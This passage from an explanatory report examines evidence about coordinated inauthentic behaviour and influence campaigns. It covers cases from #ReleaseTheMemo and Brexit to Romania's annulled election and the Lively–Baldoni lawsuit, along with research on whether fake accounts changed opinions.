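The dashboard's most consequential use came in January 2018. Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee had voted to let all House members read a memo by their staff that drew on classified material, and #ReleaseTheMemo became hugely popular on Twitter. On January 23, Feinstein and Schiff (2018), the senior Democrats on the Senate Judiciary and House Intelligence committees, wrote to Twitter and Facebook asking them to investigate Russian bots and trolls. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Feinstein, Schiff Request Twitter and Facebook Conduct Investigation of Russian Bot Activity* cites the Alliance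 as its source for the scale of the effort.

The Daily Beast's *Source* soon reported, citing someone familiar with Twitter's early analysis, that authentic American accounts were driving the hashtag. Emails published five years later support that report. According to *Twitter Files Part XIV*, Roth had reviewed the accounts behind the first 50 tweets, found that none showed "any signs of affiliation to Russia", and described engagement as "overwhelmingly organic".

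The first 50 tweets can help identify who started a hashtag, but they reveal little about the accounts that joined in later. Feinstein and Schiff (2018) complained about much the same gap in a second letter on January 31, writing that Twitter had answered only about "original content" and had not said whether Russian sources were promoting the hashtag.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy searched the takedown datasets that Twitter released after #ReleaseTheMemo spread, and found more than 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts that Twitter had tied to foreign operations, including the Internet Research Agency. But while the hashtag was spreading, the Alliance had estimated that Russian-linked actors were "a very, very small percentage" of the engagement. If the hashtag appeared in, hypothetically, 500,000 tweets, removing 5,000 of them would reduce the total by 1%.

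Foreign accounts took part in the campaign, as the two Democrats suspected, and Twitter's staff had good reason to call it organic. The total of 5,000 mentions doesn't show how many came early enough to help the hashtag spread, or how many real users saw them.

### Russian accounts and the Brexit vote

People often conflate two accusations about the 2016 referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union, one of which concerned bots. City, University of London announced in *13,500-strong Twitter bot army disappeared shortly after EU referendum, research reveals* (2017) that the 13,500 accounts had posted almost 65,000 messages in four weeks, with a "clear slant" towards leaving. That is about five messages per account.

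Bastos and Mercea conducted the study behind the announcement. While mapping opinion on Brexit, they noticed that more than 5% of the accounts using referendum hashtags had vanished after the vote, and they classed 13,493 of these as bot-like. Twitter checked the list and told Parliament that it had removed 71% of the accounts for breaking its spam rules and that 1% had registered in Russia. In a letter quoted by Business Insider, the company said it lacked strong enough evidence to link the accounts conclusively to Russia or the Internet Research Agency.

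Bastos and Mercea regard the 71% as partial confirmation of their findings, though not as direct proof that the accounts were automated. It may be weaker confirmation than it appears, because they had selected accounts that were already gone. Suspension is a common reason for accounts to disappear, so a random sample of vanished accounts would probably also have included many suspended ones. A better test would compare the 71% with the suspension rate among vanished accounts that the classifier had labelled human. They also acknowledge at least two mistakes, both involving highly connected accounts, one belonging to the provocateur Milo Yiannopoulos and the other to a local campaigner for the UK Independence Party.

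More than 250 news articles covered Bastos and Mercea's study, and members of Parliament cited it in a debate on Russian interference. Bastos and Mercea had found no evidence that bots substantively altered the Brexit debate on Twitter, a much milder conclusion than the phrase "bot army" suggests.

The other accusation was that the Internet Research Agency had worked on the referendum. Press Gazette's *Twitter finds 49 accounts linked to Russian troll factory* reports that Twitter told Parliament it had found 49 suspected agency accounts active during the campaign, and that they had posted 942 tweets about the referendum, which received 461 retweets and 637 likes. Twitter said these were less than 0.02% of all tweets about the referendum, which implies a total of more than 4.7 million. If the two counts used similar definitions, the 65,000 messages from the supposed bot army would be under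 1.4% of that total.

The Press Association found more agency activity than Twitter had reported. The Herald puts the Press Association's count at over 2,400 tweets from at least 154 accounts. This is compatible with Twitter's figure because it also covers posts about refugees, the 2017 general election and the UK in general.

Facebook disclosed even less. According to Business Insider, the company said a Russian-backed agency had spent about $1 on ads that at most 200 people in Britain saw. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee, objected that Facebook had done "no work" to look for Russian activity beyond the Internet Research Agency.

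Collins had a point, because the tiny figures cover only the Internet Research Agency's known accounts and ads, and Russia had other channels. In January 2019 Facebook removed 289 pages and 75 accounts that employees of the Russian state news agency Sputnik had run while posing as independent publishers. Some had been active since 2013. They weren't necessarily aimed at Britain, but a search limited to the Internet Research Agency might not have found them.

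Openly Russian outlets are another gap. The committee's *Disinformation and 'fake news'* cites an estimate by the communications agency 89 Up that anti-EU articles from Kremlin-owned media had 134 million potential impressions, against 33 million for content shared from the official Leave campaign's website. These figures are upper limits on exposure, so they can't be compared with Twitter's counts of actual likes. The British government said it had seen no evidence of "successful" interference. The committee replied that nobody can define success in retrospect, and asked the government to study how far foreign actors had targeted voters.

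### The Benalla affair

In July 2018 *Le Monde* revealed that Alexandre Benalla, a security aide to President Macron of France, had attacked a protester on May Day while posing as a police officer. The story prompted an unusually large number of tweets. EU DisinfoLab, a Belgian nonprofit that studies disinformation, published an analysis of them on August 8. According to Sputnik (2018), the group found that 1% of the accounts had posted 44% of the tweets, and that 27% of those very active accounts were "Russophile".

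Politicians and a government spokesperson took EU DisinfoLab's study as a sign of Russian meddling. *French Twitterati furious over ‘Russophiles’ report*, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, quotes the group's definition of a “Russophile” as someone who regularly and publicly shares articles from RT and Sputnik and promotes a pro-Russian narrative. A French opponent of Macron could easily meet that definition and also have good reason to tweet furiously about Benalla. In RT's *Blogger challenges DisinfoLab NGO over Twitter users data abuse*, Alexandre Alaphilippe, a director of EU DisinfoLab, said that the study had never claimed to detect Russian meddling and that politicians had exploited it. RT and Sputnik had an obvious interest in the dispute, but these articles quote the group's own account of its work.

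The study's text supports Alaphilippe. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022) quotes its introduction, where the analysts accept that the scandal existed independently of social media and ask whether the hyperactivity came from activists or from artificial inflation contaminated by disinformation. They collected data on 55,000 users and sorted more than 3,300 accounts into four political communities. They said that one of these, around the left-wing party La France insoumise, contained some false positives. They worked from public tweets, which could show who shared RT's articles but not where the accounts logged in or who directed them, so they could not confirm or rule out a hidden operation within the 27%.

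To answer critics, EU DisinfoLab and Nicolas Vanderbiest, the volunteer who did much of the analysis, put spreadsheets online containing account names, profile descriptions and, in one file, political classifications. The release led to a second dispute, and by October the French data protection regulator had received 241 complaints. The Belgian authority at first proposed a warning and a reprimand, but the French regulator pressed for a fine. Enforcement Tracker records a fine of €2,700 for EU DisinfoLab, and Conformally records one of €1,200 for Vanderbiest.

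Gallwitz and Kreil's demand for a list of accounts is much harder to meet after this case, because publishing the list can expose real people to harassment over political labels that may be wrong. Hamilton 68 avoided that harm by keeping its list secret, but this prevented outsiders from checking the accounts. Giving independent researchers confidential access reduces both problems, if somebody is willing to provide it.

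### Six networks with a small audience

For its 2022 release on the midterm networks, Twitter identified the accounts and gave their posts to a research consortium, whose members were free to disagree with the company.

| Twitter's name for the network | Technical links | Accounts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MENA1 | Iran | 37 | 109,410 |
| MENA2 | Iran and Israel | 16 | 24,579 |
| MENA3 | Iran | 5 | 5,832 |
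| APAC1 | China | 3 | 396 |
| APAC2 | China | 22 | 255,604 |
| APAC3 | China | 1,872 | 310,043 |

Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) got no likes. DiResta and colleagues concluded that the networks had not achieved significant engagement and that authentic American users dominated the conversations the networks had tried to join.

APAC3 wrote 44% of the tweets behind the 84% figure and mostly posted about subjects other than American politics. Even if none of its tweets had been liked, at least 71% of the other five networks' tweets would have had no likes. Retweets complicate the figure more, because likes normally go to the original author. The 84% probably counts retweets, since the researchers' totals for individual accounts do. One APAC2 account retweeted others more than 300 times a day for over two months. The share of original posts with no likes may therefore have been well below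 84%.

A few accounts found an audience. MENA2 produced only 3.5% of the tweets but received about 1.36 million likes, an average of 55 per tweet. One of its personas, "Alicia Smith", had more than 24,000 followers. A MENA3 account posed as a progressive group called 10Votes and endorsed candidates. A candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook, and the account of John Fetterman, a Senate candidate, replied with thanks. Another persona asked organizers in Florida how to join an abortion-rights rally, then apologized, saying a business trip had come up.

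None of this shows that the networks changed people's opinions, and some of the likes might have come from other fake accounts. But a single total for all six networks would have hidden the few accounts that real people were replying to.

### Who can still check

Elon Musk bought Twitter the day after that release, and the arrangement soon broke down. DiResta writes that cooperation between platforms and researchers became "radioactive" within months, as congressional investigators and journalists working on the Twitter Files portrayed it as a censorship scheme. By early 2024, X (formerly Twitter) had largely withdrawn from the system companies used to share information about influence networks. The Stanford Internet Observatory found 81 China-linked accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them.

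The observatory has since closed, after publishing more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. The US government has dismantled the Global Engagement Center, the State Department's unit for countering foreign propaganda. DiResta, who helped run some of the work that came under attack, blames political pressure for the closures. Those who called the work censorship would dispute that. The loss of outside scrutiny is less debatable. When X announced in August 2026 that it had found a large network of suspected Chinese accounts, it disclosed far less than Twitter used to give researchers.

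The main legal route to platform data is now Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Qualifying researchers, including some at nonprofits, can ask a platform directly for data that is already public on its service. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request data that is not public. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure.

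Vetted access could in principle help researchers learn what public posts don't show, such as who saw a set of posts or how a platform decided to remove some accounts. But the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights, so a purely American dispute may not qualify. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if the data would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, and it might well do so for the login signals it uses to catch fake accounts. The supermarket's director couldn't apply on the company's behalf, and vetting is poorly suited to a surge that lasts a week.

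Access also depends on enforcement. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act. One of its three grounds was that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, partly by barring them in its terms of service from collecting it automatically. The other two were misleading verification badges and an inadequate archive of advertisements.

In November 2025 X began showing users the country or region where it believes each account is based, information that only the platform used to have. Users soon found accounts that posed as patriotic Americans but were labeled as based in Africa, South Asia or Eastern Europe. Such a label is useful evidence against an account that claims to be posting from Texas, but much weaker evidence against one that doesn't state a location, because emigrants, students abroad and travelers also argue about their home country's politics.

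X warns that travel and VPNs can affect an account's location label, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind it. An operator who knows about the label can choose a connection in the right country, so a plausible location is weak evidence that an account is genuine. A foreign label doesn't establish a motive either. X pays some users according to the engagement they attract, so a person in Lagos or Dhaka has a commercial reason to imitate an angry American even if no government is involved.

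## Payments, leaked files and court evidence

A bank transfer, a contract, a list of instructions or a colleague's testimony could settle whether the person in Lagos was working for anyone. This evidence comes from the people who ordered, ran or carried out a campaign. It can also come from a company whose tools they used, such as OpenAI, whose account records figure in the later dispute over American data centers.

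Suppose a rival secretly pays an influencer to criticize the supermarket. The account has a real name and ten years of holiday photographs, and its owner logs in from one phone in the right town and does not coordinate with other accounts. Every method described so far would correctly rule out a bot or a troll but miss the payment, which a single invoice would expose.

Operators can also explain why detection fails. In New York Magazine's *Your Feed Is the Product of a Stealth Marketing Campaign* (2026), Joe Lim describes running Floodify, a company that at its peak had 65,000 dummy accounts promoting music and other products for paying clients. Lim says it posted 50,000 videos on a typical day. If both figures describe the same period, the average account posted less than one video a day, so a search for unusually frequent posting would have missed most of the accounts. Lim's estimate that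 90% of what people see online is disguised advertising deserves much less trust, because Floodify's records covered only its own accounts and people who sell promotion have reason to exaggerate its influence.

Paperwork has similar weaknesses. An agency that bills the rival for 500 negative posts may have delivered only 50, and an invoice for one critic isn't evidence that anyone paid the others. Even a complete record of payments and posts can't show who read the posts or what those readers would have thought without them.

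### Combining different kinds of evidence

*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) describes a procedure for identifying who is responsible for a campaign. The paper was written for NATO's communications center in Riga and the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats. The procedure combines technical, behavioral and contextual evidence, which may come from public sources, a company's private data or secret intelligence.

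In the supermarket's case, the two phones behind 50 accounts would be technical evidence. Behavioral evidence would cover how the accounts operated, for example whether they deleted their posts once a hashtag had trended. Contextual evidence would include the rival's motive and what else it was doing that week. Motive is weak evidence by itself, since a rival chain benefits from a food recall even if it does nothing. Combining the three is useful mainly because they tend to fail for different reasons. An operator can fake a location with a VPN, but it would take far more effort to also fake a working routine and a payroll that point to the same innocent company.

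The practical difficulty is getting access to evidence, and Pamment and Smith acknowledge that some of it is much easier to get than the rest. In Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken*, they argue that agencies and companies with secret evidence need better open-source researchers if they want people to see their attributions as objective.

The framework also has to distinguish degrees of state responsibility. A government might run accounts with its own staff, hire a contractor or leave sympathizers alone, and a headline that "Russia did it" could describe any of these. NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026), which tests the framework on real cases, includes a legal and ethical assessment, a statement of confidence and a "spectrum of state responsibility".

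Evidence from inside a campaign is particularly good for showing intent, which Thiele and colleagues propose as the defining feature of manipulation. Messages between the planners may state that intent outright.

### Different standards of proof

A platform can remove accounts if it decides they broke its rules. Naming a sponsor is a separate decision, which Twitter left open for the midterm networks. Intelligence agencies do name governments, usually with a stated level of confidence. Even "high confidence" means only that the analysts think their evidence is good, and that evidence may come from sources they won't disclose.

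In an American civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. California requires "clear and convincing evidence" of oppression, fraud or malice for punitive damages, a rule that federal judge Lewis Liman quotes in *Opinion and Order* (2026). Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is stricter still but has no official percentage.

A civil verdict can be less certain than it appears, because jurors usually decide each element of a claim separately. Suppose they think it 70% likely that there was a campaign against the supermarket, 70% likely that the rival ran it if there was one, and 70% likely that it caused the lost sales if the rival ran it. Each element passes the 50% mark. The probability that all three are true is

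0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%

so the rival could lose a case in which the whole accusation is probably false. The reverse also happens. A plaintiff may fail because a judge excludes a document or the wrong company is in the dock, and neither outcome is evidence that the campaign didn't exist.

### The Chinese emails

People had long suspected the Chinese government of hiring as many as two million people to argue its case online under false names. These writers were known as the "50c party", after the fifty cents each supposedly earned per post. In 2014 somebody leaked emails sent to the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in southeastern China. The emails included reports of posts that workers had written for the government. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) used them to study 43,757 posts known to come from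 these workers.

Almost none of the posts argued with anyone. Most praised China, the Communist Party's revolutionary history or other patriotic symbols, and they often came in bursts. King, Pan and Roberts concluded that the government wanted to change the subject when people might otherwise organize collective action. The rumored payment of fifty cents per post also seems to have been a myth. According to Harvard Magazine's *China's Social-Media Smoke Screen*, most of the writers were government employees, and there was no evidence that they were paid extra.

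The leak also showed that the public had been using the wrong sign to identify 50c posts. King and colleagues found that the vast majority of posts openly accused of being 50c argued for the government's side. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of fabricated posts and 40% of sincere supporters' posts argue this way. An argumentative post then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05, so the arguing that prompted the accusation would be good evidence against it.

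The researchers estimated from this one district that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year nationwide. That total is much less certain than the description of the known posts, because it depends on how similar other districts were. The leak contains no data on whether the posts distracted anyone.

### South Korean agents and their accounts

South Korean prosecutors accused the National Intelligence Service of secretly trying to influence the 2012 presidential election. In *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019) used court records from the criminal case to identify 1,008 Twitter accounts that the agency's agents controlled. They compared these with ordinary users in data collected at the time. Traces of coordination separated the two groups better than any characteristic of individual accounts.

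Their explanation is the principal-agent problem, the economic term for the difficulty of getting other people to do your work the way you want. The organizer wants the agents' accounts to pass for independent citizens. The agents may not care much about the cause, and the organizer can't watch every tweet, so they save effort by repeating themselves and reposting one another. A campaign of true believers might leave fewer such traces.

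An earlier study, *How to Manipulate Social Media* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2017), grouped the accounts twice, once by activity and once by the text of their tweets. Both analyses produced three groups, including one that mostly retweeted and another that posted links to news articles. The groups corresponded to several agents named in the court documents, which independently supports the grouping.

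Court lists of accounts also have gaps, because rules of evidence can exclude accounts that a campaign did run. In 2015 South Korea's Supreme Court overturned the conviction of the agency's former director because it considered two computer files, which listed many of the accounts, inadmissible. Another court convicted him again in 2017. The prosecutors had to prove that the interference was illegal, but not that it won any votes.

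Access Now's *Fake comments by real soldiers* contrasts the agency's operation with a later scandal, the "Druking" affair, in which private operators allegedly used bots to flood comment sections before the 2017 presidential election. An online influencer was at the center of the affair, allegedly with support from politicians.

### Volunteers with a script in India

In *Trend Alert*, Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues (2021) studied the 2019 Indian general election by joining 600 WhatsApp groups that supported the Bharatiya Janata Party, the right-wing party that won. This let them read instructions as organizers sent them out, without relying on a leak. A typical "trend alert" asked members to post on a chosen hashtag at a set time and gave them ready-made tweets. The researchers identified 75 such campaigns and used them to estimate the size of the wider effort, which produced hundreds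 of nationwide Twitter trends.

The WhatsApp messages suggest that organizers controlled the text and timing of the tweets, but supporters chose whether to take part. The tweets could therefore be sincere and still belong to a campaign. Someone who saw only the tweets would have found a burst of identical messages and might well have blamed bots.

Jakesch and colleagues could also check whether the organizers got what they asked for, by seeing whether their hashtags trended on Twitter. Most payment records don't allow such a check. Even so, a popular party's hashtag may sometimes trend without help, and trending doesn't show that anyone changed their vote.

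### Romania's annulled election

On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate who had declared no campaign spending, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. Ten days later the president declassified intelligence files on the campaign. The domestic intelligence service described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. The files compared the methods to Russian operations in neighboring countries, but the published versions contained no direct proof that Russia had run the accounts. On December 6 the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology.

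TikTok said it had removed several covert networks, some supporting Georgescu and at least one supporting another candidate. According to TikTok payment data also cited in the files, one user had sent $381,000 in a month to accounts promoting Georgescu. That is strong evidence that the promotion had a financial backer, but it doesn't show whether he was spending his own money.

Influencers posted descriptions of an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters supplied Georgescu's name. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the funding for these posts to the National Liberal Party, one of Georgescu's opponents. The party denied paying to promote him. Judged only by their content and timing, the posts could easily have been mistaken for part of a Russian operation.

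In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone, because outsiders cannot verify it. That September, prosecutors indicted Georgescu for allegedly plotting against the constitutional order after the annulment, which he denies doing. A conviction would not establish who ran the TikTok accounts, let alone how many of his votes they produced.

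### Lively v. Wayfarer

A lawsuit between Hollywood actors almost put the director's fifth claim before a jury. Blake Lively and Justin Baldoni starred in *It Ends With Us*, which Baldoni also directed. When the film came out in August 2024, many posts called Lively a bully, a "mean girl" and "tone deaf". In December she sued Baldoni, his company Wayfarer Studios and others. Liman, the judge in the case, summarizes her main allegations as sexual harassment on the set, followed by a smear campaign to punish her for complaining. Baldoni denied them and countersued, but Liman dismissed the countersuit in June 2025.

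Lively had unusually good evidence from the operators' side. Melissa Nathan, a crisis publicist working for Baldoni, had recommended a contractor named Jed Wallace, whose services she called "most importantly untraceable" in a text message quoted in Spitfire News' *The Blake Lively story that isn't being told*. According to Lively's complaint, on the day of the premiere Nathan passed on a message from Wallace: "We are crushing it on Reddit."

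Lively alleged that the work cost between $75,000 and $175,000. Soap Central's *Inside Blake Lively- Justin Baldoni legal battle* reports texts in which Nathan put Wallace's fee at $30,000 a month for August, September and October, or $90,000 in all. The fee was partly for "social fan engagement" that would answer negative accounts and help change the narrative. That wording could refer to a team of fake fans or to monitoring discussions and encouraging real fans.

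Baldoni's side disputed what this evidence meant. Its *Amended Complaint* (2025) called Lively's evidence "doctored", and its countersuit described the online reaction as organic, as Spitfire News' *Flooding the zone against Blake Lively* recounts. Jennifer Abel, another of Baldoni's publicists, wrote in a private Facebook group that the team hadn't needed to carry out its plan "because the internet was doing the work for us". Abel had an obvious reason to say so after the accusation became public, but her statement also fits the possibility that the publicists prepared a plan and the public then turned against Lively on its own.

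#### From the messages to the posts

The messages were good evidence of a plan, but they didn't identify the posts. In *Can Expert Witnesses Prove A Smear Campaign?*, a civil litigator who hosts the podcast Allegedly Golden went through the filings and concluded that nobody could trace a single post or comment to the defendants. Lively's lawyers argued that this was because the other side had deleted records, and they asked Liman to tell the jury so.

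They also used the court's power to demand documents, something no academic researcher can do. In July 2025 they subpoenaed Google for account information about a group of video makers, including three journalists, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. They later dropped parts of that effort. The Tracker also reports that in December a Florida court ordered Popcorned Planet, a YouTube channel that had covered the dispute, to hand over its communications with Baldoni. Subpoenas like these might expose a paid collaborator who looks genuine, but they can also draw commentators into a lawsuit for criticizing the plaintiff.

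Reddit checked its records and told Spitfire News that it had found "no signs of scaled manipulation" related to the two actors. It had detected and discarded some downvotes from suspicious users. This is evidence against a large vote-buying operation on Reddit, but it is less informative about whether a few hired people wrote comments from established accounts.

Moderators of a pro-Lively forum described posts about Wallace or Baldoni's lawyer falling from more than 20 upvotes to zero within 15 minutes. A researcher who had bought Reddit votes for an experiment told Spitfire News that most arrived after 10 or 15 minutes. The similar timing hints at bought votes, but Reddit had also warned a pro-Baldoni forum for interfering with the pro-Lively one, and angry fans can downvote just as fast. The moderators were also describing events after Lively went public in December, so their account is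 poor evidence about August.

The same confusion over dates affects a widely shared figure. Zhouhan Chen, founder of the analytics firm Information Tracer, reviewed the top 500 posts about the lawsuit and found signs of inorganic activity in more than 80% of the pro-Baldoni tweets, according to The Express Tribune's *Data analyst examining Johnny Depp's bot campaign claims 80% of pro-Baldoni tweets*. Those signs included new accounts, repetitive posting and a focus on one topic, which are also typical of people who join a platform to follow a trial. The posts also can't have caused the backlash, which began four months before Lively filed the lawsuit. NBC News' *What drove the Blake Lively backlash?* reports that Gudea, the firm behind the Chappell Roan figures, found "inauthentic engagement" around Lively in August 2024, the month of the backlash. That would support the director's second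 claim, but not the fifth.

#### Three experts, three methods

Lively and Wayfarer both hired experts to say whether the August backlash was authentic, and *Allegedly Golden* describes their work in some detail. The experts used different data and methods, and Lively's two flatly contradicted Wayfarer's. All of them admitted that they had never offered such an opinion in court before.

Dina Mayzlin, an expert for Lively, compared the wording of hostile posts with planning documents from The Agency Group, Nathan's firm. Words such as "bully" and "tone deaf" appeared in both, and Mayzlin inferred that the defendants had caused the negative posts. But crisis publicists are hired partly to predict what critics will say, so a competent plan would share words with a genuine backlash too. The comparison would have been much stronger if an odd phrase or unpublished detail had appeared first in the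 plan and later in the posts. Wayfarer's lawyers pointed out that Mayzlin had not identified any other possible cause.

Aron Culotta, also for Lively, measured how often the top comment under TikTok videos about each actor was hostile. The share hostile to Lively in August 2024 was far above her usual level. This is decent evidence for the first of the director's claims, that the shift was real. But the comparison can't distinguish hired commenters from newcomers who had seen the film's publicity and disliked her interviews.

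Wayfarer's expert, Nicole Alexander, who had worked on identifying inauthentic activity at Meta, found that criticism rose on several platforms at about the same time, fell back, and rose again when Lively sued. In her experience coordinated campaigns don't follow that pattern, and organizing one across so many sites at once would be practically impossible. The claim that it would be practically impossible is hard to accept if Lim is telling the truth that Floodify posted to four platforms every day. The pattern doesn't settle the question either, because a short campaign and a short scandal can both produce it. Alexander's stronger point was that nobody outside the platforms had all the data needed to answer the question.

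A fairer comparison would have given all three experts the same posts, along with posts about several other celebrities who had a bad press tour but no known campaign against them. Mayzlin could then have counted how often "tone deaf" appears in posts about those other celebrities, and Alexander could have tested whether the curve distinguishes a campaign from a scandal.

#### What the judge decided

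On April 2, 2026, Liman dismissed ten of Lively's thirteen claims in a 152-page ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blake Lively-Justin Baldoni Case Is an Employer Cautionary Tale* (2026). The harassment claims failed largely because Lively was an independent contractor, not an employee. Three claims survived: retaliation, aiding and abetting retaliation, and breach of a contract that forbade retaliation.

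Liman found only that a reasonable jury could conclude that retaliation had happened, not that it had, as Goodman (2026) explains in *From Allegations to Adjudication! Court Strips Lively–Baldoni Case to a Retaliation Reckoning*. Some news coverage still treated the surviving claims as confirmation of the smear campaign. The evidence of retaliation was mostly text messages, emails and sworn testimony, as Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Lights, Camera… Liability* (2026) describes. It included messages in which a press aide of Baldoni's discussed "amplifying" a video critical of Lively, according to Particle.news' *Judge Narrows Blake Lively Case Against Justin Baldoni*.

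The legal question was also narrower than the one people argued about online. Greenberg Traurig's *Hollywood Production Dispute Highlights Reach of FEHA Retaliation Protections* (2026) reports that the court considered the alleged acts together and asked whether such conduct was reasonably likely to harm Lively's future work and standing. Feeding hostile stories to journalists could meet that test without any fake accounts, so Lively could have won on retaliation even if nearly all the angry posts were sincere.

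Damages would have been harder to prove. An expert for Lively estimated up to $230 million in lost earnings and profits and at least $40 million in harm to her reputation, according to Reuters' *Blake Lively, Justin Baldoni lawyers spar over damages* (2026). A lawyer for Wayfarer called the figures "pie-in-the-sky". Lively's own lawyers acknowledged that some of the backlash was genuine, according to Soap Central. A jury would therefore have needed a way to separate losses caused by the defendants from losses caused by the public's genuine dislike.

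Liman arranged to question the three social media experts on May 8, ten days before the trial. On May 7 the parties told the court that they had settled. The court therefore never ruled on whether the experts' methods were reliable enough for a jury to hear, and no jury decided whether there had been a campaign or what effect it had. The settlement is weak evidence for either side's account, because both were paying several law firms and faced an unpredictable trial.

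In June 2026 Liman ruled on a dispute left unresolved by the settlement, finding that Lively could recover legal fees for defending herself against Baldoni's defamation claim but not the extra damages she had sought, according to ABA Journal's *Blake Lively can seek legal fees against Justin Baldoni in defamation case* (2026). A California law that protects people who report harassment in good faith allowed the fees, and Liman could award them without deciding why so many people had turned against Lively.

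## Whether fake accounts changed anyone's opinion

Even a complete payroll for a campaign wouldn't prove the managing director's fifth claim, that the shift would not have happened without the fake accounts. That claim compares two versions of the same week:

effect of the accounts = what happened − what would have happened without them

Nobody can observe how the discussion would have gone without the fake accounts. Removing their posts from the data doesn't show this, because the posts they provoked are still there. Researchers have to estimate it, usually from people who saw fewer of the fake accounts' posts or from days when those accounts posted little or nothing.

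### Posts, views, replies and opinions

Suppose fake accounts publish 2,000 posts attacking the supermarket. The posts appear in 400,000 people's feeds, 50,000 people read at least one, 300 reply, and 40 think worse of the chain than they otherwise would have. An accuser could truthfully cite any of these numbers, but only the last measures changes of opinion. Even the replies don't show that anyone was persuaded, because all 300 could come from loyal customers defending the chain.

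Cyabra's *The Bot Network Collapse That Exposed Iran’s Influence Operation* credits a network of fake accounts backing Scottish independence with 224 million potential views and more than 126,000 engagements. That is about one engagement for every 1,800 potential views. Potential views aren't actual views, and some of the engagements may have been fake too.

Ben Nimmo, who has investigated influence operations at Graphika, Meta and OpenAI, proposed the Breakout Scale in 2020 to compare how far operations spread.

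| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media report its content |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

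The scale is useful because an investigator can apply it while an operation is still running, using evidence that other people can check. But it measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it changes anyone's opinion. If a newspaper quotes a fake complaint to mock it, the operation reaches category 4 even if it persuades no readers. A fake post that persuades 200 members of one parents' group stays in category 1.

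### Two studies of Russian accounts

To find out whether posts changed opinions, researchers need to know what people thought before and after seeing them. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, had this information for 1,496 Americans who had given the polling firm YouGov access to their Twitter account details. They answered questions in April 2016 and again just before the November presidential election, and afterwards reported how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and used Twitter's lists to identify the Internet Research Agency's posts.

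The researchers couldn't tell which posts respondents had read, so they counted people as exposed if a post from the Russian campaign was available in their timeline. By this measure, 63% of respondents were exposed at least once in eight months. That share of all American Twitter users would be about 32 million people.

One percent of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Based on the study's totals, that works out to some 30,000 exposures each for the top 1%, about 15 people, while the bottom 90% averaged around ten in eight months. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who already favored Donald Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organizations and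 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure had changed their views differently from everyone else. They looked at ideology, eight issues such as the border wall, and how far apart respondents thought the two candidates were, and found no meaningful relationship with exposure. Because a study can miss a real effect, they also tested how large an effect they could rule out. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, they ruled out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but smaller shifts remain possible. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, that limit would be six points.

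The study's best estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Trump won Michigan by only about 0.2 points, a smaller margin than the 0.77-point Wisconsin win that the study uses for comparison and calls the closest. Each voter who switches sides also changes the margin by two votes. The interval therefore includes effects large enough to decide a very close state, though the study found no evidence that one occurred. Exposure was not randomly assigned, and the researchers stress that they can't confidently call the relationships causal.

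Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, studied a later period and looked at direct interaction with the agency's accounts, such as liking a post or following an account. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week, first in October 2017 and again in November. About 19% had interacted with the accounts. For those people, the agency accounted for an average of 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

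To measure change, the researchers compared 44 people who first interacted with the agency between the two surveys to 1,106 people who never had. They found no significant effect on any of six outcomes, including feelings about the other party, political ideology and the number of political accounts people followed.

With only 44 people in one group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. For a simple comparison, the standard error is roughly

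√(1/44 + 1/1,106) = 0.15 standard deviations

and the true effect has to be about 2.8 times as large, or 0.43 standard deviations, for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers' statistical adjustments may have improved on this a little. They also ran a longer check, covering February 2016 to April 2018, in which 213 people had interacted with the accounts. The same arithmetic gives a detectable effect of about 0.21, and they again found nothing, but the only outcome available was a five-point ideology scale.

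The timing may also have hidden an effect. Twitter had already suspended many of the agency's accounts, which cut the number active each day from about 300 to 100. The main comparison also left out people who had interacted with the agency before the first survey, probably including some of its most receptive followers.

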